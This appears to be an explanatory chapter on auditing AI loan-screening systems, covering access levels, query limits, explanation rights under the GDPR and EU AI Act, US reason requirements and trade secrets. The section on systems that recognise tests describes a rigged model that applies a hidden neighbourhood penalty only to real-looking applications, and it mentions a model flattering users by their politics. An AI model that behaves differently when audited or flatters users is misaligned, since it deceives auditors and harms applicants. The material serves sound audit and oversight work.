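When a bank publishes its formula, anyone can check the arithmetic. Most outsiders examining an AI system have much less information. What they can learn about its aggregation rule depends on what its owner lets them see, and the owner may also mislead them. European and American law give some refused applicants a right to an explanation, but it may not be the explanation they need.

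### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the network's parameters (the numbers set in training) and its internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two and may include the probabilities behind an output. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as its training data.

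The table applies these levels to the loan screen, assuming a neural network runs it. The first row is for an auditor who has only a file of past decisions.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor learns about the loan screen |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded verdicts | Fit a formula to past decisions | Which kinds of past applicants it approved |
| Free queries | Choose the cases and repeat them | That approval takes both income and repayment history, and that low debt never matters |
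| Output probabilities | Measure how far each case is from the pass mark | The size of the interaction |
| Parameters | Read and edit the network's internal state | Where the network combines the two signals |

Recorded verdicts are the weakest evidence about how the system combines signals, because the auditor can't separate the effects of signals that always occurred together. But the system produced these verdicts before anyone audited it, so it can't have adjusted them for the auditor. The auditor still has to check that the record is complete.

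*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, uses the same terms differently. There, grey-box access means the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a company holds when it deploys another firm's model, whereas Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view inside the network. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditors could see.

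### How far free queries go

Casper and colleagues argue that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from queries alone. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about tests for dangerous abilities and adds that the results depend on how evaluators try to draw those abilities out.

The problem is smaller for a system with a few known signals. Eight requests cover every profile the loan screen can receive. If a language model reads applicants' letters instead, an auditor can't test every possible letter. If the auditor submits 3,000 letters drawn at random from real ones and finds no improper refusals, they can be 95% confident that the rate of improper refusals is below about 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Among a million applicants, it still allows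 up to about 1,000 improper refusals.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access produces evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and makes repeated testing easy. The paper also claims that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but this holds only if the audited version is the one the company deploys and the system responds to the auditor's requests as it would to anyone else's.

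### What probabilities and parameters add

Output probabilities make an audit much more efficient. Suppose the loan screen gives a probability of approval with log-odds of (score − 50)/10. An applicant with neither signal has log-odds of −5, income alone gives −4, repayment history alone gives −3, and both give +1. The interaction is then

1 − (−4) − (−3) + (−5) = 3,

which corresponds to 30 points of score. Four requests are enough to find it. If the system instead drew a yes or no at random with these probabilities, the auditor would need about 700 repeats of each case just to tell an applicant with income alone (1.8% approvals) from one with neither signal (0.7%).

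This shortcut works less well for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. By the time the model writes "approve", its reasoning may have made that word almost certain, so the word's probability is a poor measure of how close the case was. The auditor then has to have the model reason through the same case many times and count the verdicts.

Access to the parameters helps most with signals that the auditor can't test exhaustively. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users by adapting to their politics. An auditor who queries the model and doesn't find this behaviour still can't rule it out. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal state whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt. An auditor could look for an applicant's ethnicity in a lender's model the same way. But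 finding ethnicity there would not prove that the model uses it, and a classifier that doesn't find it may be too weak to detect it.

The parameters also don't reveal everything about a deployed system. A bank might prompt an ordinary language model to refuse certain applicants. An auditor who had the parameters but not the prompt would miss the most important part of the decision rule.

More recent papers suggest that outsiders' access has not improved much. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access still depends on the developer's discretion and often consists of black-box queries. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more secretive and so increasing the demand for black-box methods, although some developers release at least part of their systems.

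Querying a system freely is usually the best way to start studying how it combines known signals, because the auditor can measure their effect on the verdict directly. Deeper access is more valuable when the auditor suspects deception or a signal that nobody has listed.

### Systems that recognise a test

Casper and colleagues warn that a company that knows how auditors will test its system can change the answers on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Explanation methods have the same weakness. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that two of these methods could produce innocent-looking explanations for a discriminatory classifier. The two were SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to a system's answers on altered copies of one case. Many of the altered copies that such methods create don't resemble real cases, so a system can detect them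 and apply a different rule to them.

Suppose a rigged version of the loan screen deducts 20 points for living in a certain neighbourhood, but only on applications that look real. Residents with sufficient income and a good history then score 40 instead of 60, and the screen refuses them. An auditor who tests artificial applicants would wrongly conclude that neighbourhood has a weight of zero, and more tests of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident.

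No method based on queries alone can rule this out completely. For any finite list of test cases, a second system could give the same answers on the list and different answers everywhere else. Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

The most useful assumption is that the system can't distinguish tests from ordinary cases. An auditor can do a lot to make this true by submitting realistic applications, unannounced, through the same channel as everyone else. If the tests are also a random sample of the cases that matter, the earlier limit of 3 divided by the number of tests applies to the system's real behaviour.

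The auditor can also resubmit old applications. If the bank's records show that it refused 200 residents of the neighbourhood who had both signals, and the screen approves the same applications during the audit, the two sets of verdicts don't come from the same rule. The bank may have updated its system since, so the discrepancy doesn't prove deception, but the bank has to explain it. The same check is worthwhile with white-box access, because a company could hand over a network it doesn't use.

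### Explanations that omit the deciding signal

An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose another lender gives one point for every €1,000 of annual income, secretly deducts 10 points for living in certain neighbourhoods, and requires 50 points for approval. An applicant from one of those neighbourhoods who earns €55,000 scores 45. The lender tells her that it would have approved her with an income of €60,000. This is true, but it omits that the lender would also have approved her at her current income if she had lived in a neighbourhood without the deduction.

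Anyone who chooses which alternative to mention can therefore hide an improper signal by mentioning a respectable one. An auditor can expose the omission by changing the address and keeping the income the same. The applicant usually can't run that test, so she depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her.

### The European right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had been made, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts.

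CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. Although the credit company had not itself refused the contract, the EU's highest court had already ruled in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023) that calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

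In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A clear account of a rule the company did not apply is therefore not enough. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her personal data the system used. It must also cover any difference between the result the company had given her and the result of the actual profiling.

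The court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. An auditor does something similar when changing one signal and comparing the verdicts.

An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that are given the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. This material would be excellent for an auditor, who could test the declared rule against the recorded scores. An explanation that meets the court's standard is easier for an applicant to understand but harder for her to verify.

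### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a separate right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right also covers a loan officer's decision based on a system's output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

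It is less clear when this right takes effect. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the amended list of exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not include Article 86, which suggests that the right already applies. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for credit assessment. Because the right depends on this classification, it may have little practical effect before then.

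Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to most high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. Read literally, this means a bank could use its current loan-screening system well beyond December 2027 without any duty under Article 86. A court might read these provisions differently, but an applicant whom a bank refuses today has a stronger case under the GDPR. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

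### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The statement of reasons must be specific, indicate the principal reasons, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

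The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, has applied them to AI. In a 2022 circular, quoted in Visbanking's *CFPB: Borrowers Entitled to Explanation for Credit Denial*, it said that lenders who use complex algorithms must still disclose their specific, principal reasons. In 2023 it added that these lenders often can't rely on the checklist of reasons in the official sample forms.

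The CFPB withdrew a number of guidance documents in May 2025, many of them about this Act or Regulation B, according to Steptoe's *CFPB withdraws guidance on immigrant fair lending*. The duty to give reasons applies whether or not the two AI documents remain in effect, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal a statute or a regulation.

Under a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the Act does not authorise claims based on disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Mondaq's *CFPB finalizes rule to scale back ECOA protections* describes this and other changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. An audit regression showing that a neutral signal harms one group may therefore no longer support a claim under the Act, but evidence that a lender gave a false reason still could.

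### What the refused applicant learns

An applicant to the original loan screen who has a good repayment history but too little income scores 20 points and needs 50. An American lender could give her a single reason, "insufficient income". The notice appears to meet the standard, because the reason is specific, describes a factor that the system scored, and was the only thing that prevented her approval.

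But the notice lists only the reasons for refusal and leaves out the signals in her favour, so she can't tell from it that the screen requires both. A bank that looked only at income would send her the same notice. Suppose she moves to another city for a better-paid job and misses several payments during the move. She now has the income but not the history, so she scores 10 and fails the screen again. The bank that looked only at income would approve her.

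A ranked list is no better for an applicant who has neither signal. The bank might list repayment history first and income second, which matches their weights of 35 and 25 in the additive fit. She may conclude that repairing her history matters most and will probably be enough, but it would raise her score only to 20. A lenient bank that approved anyone with either signal could send the same list, and repairing her history would be enough for approval there.

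Describing the effect of a change, as the European court suggested, can also mislead. If the bank changes one signal at a time for the applicant with neither enough income nor a good enough history, it will truthfully report that more income would not have changed the result, and that a better history would not have either. She could reasonably conclude that neither signal matters. The explanation has to include the effect of changing both together.

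A short explanation is sufficient for the applicant with a good repayment history. It would tell her that her income was too low, and that the bank would have approved the loan if she had earned enough and had the same history. It would add that the bank would have refused her if she had earned enough but lacked that history. The European duty supports this explanation better than the American one does, because it requires that she be able to understand which of her data the system used, including the data that helped her. It is still uncertain whether a court would require the bank to tell her that enough income without the history would have led to a refusal, since nobody asked the judges in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* about interactions between signals.

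With more signals, a bank can't describe every combination. It could instead report the smallest set of changes that would have led to approval, and the existing signals that approval would depend on. If several sets are equally small, the bank should not be free to pick the most flattering one, because it could then hide an improper signal, as the lender with the secret neighbourhood deduction did.

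### Trade secrets

Companies often resist such explanations because a scoring rule may be a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their personal data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

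The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that approach. Neither the right of access nor trade secrecy is absolute, so a supervisory authority or court has to balance them in each case, and a national law can't fix the result in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies when the information contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might.

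This seems a sensible compromise, though it makes the applicant depend on the authority's technical skill. An official who only reads the formula will learn the declared rule, but to find out whether the company applied it, the authority has to recompute recorded scores or query the system, as an auditor would. The applicant also needs very little of what companies usually want to protect. For example, the explanation proposed for the loan applicant omits the 10, 20 and 30 points in the formula.

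Auditors who need deeper access can often get it without taking a copy of the system. Casper and colleagues describe remote access that lets auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers, with mock models and data for preparing the tests. They also suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules. Remote access still carries risks, because an auditor could use some internal values to reconstruct the system's parameters. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone else needs to decide whether each objection is justified.

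The Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, to keep relevant data, and to admit inspectors, who may copy records. The office can also appoint independent experts and seek fines for misleading answers. These powers cover only the systems it supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms, so national authorities would normally remain responsible for the system an ordinary bank uses to screen loan applications.
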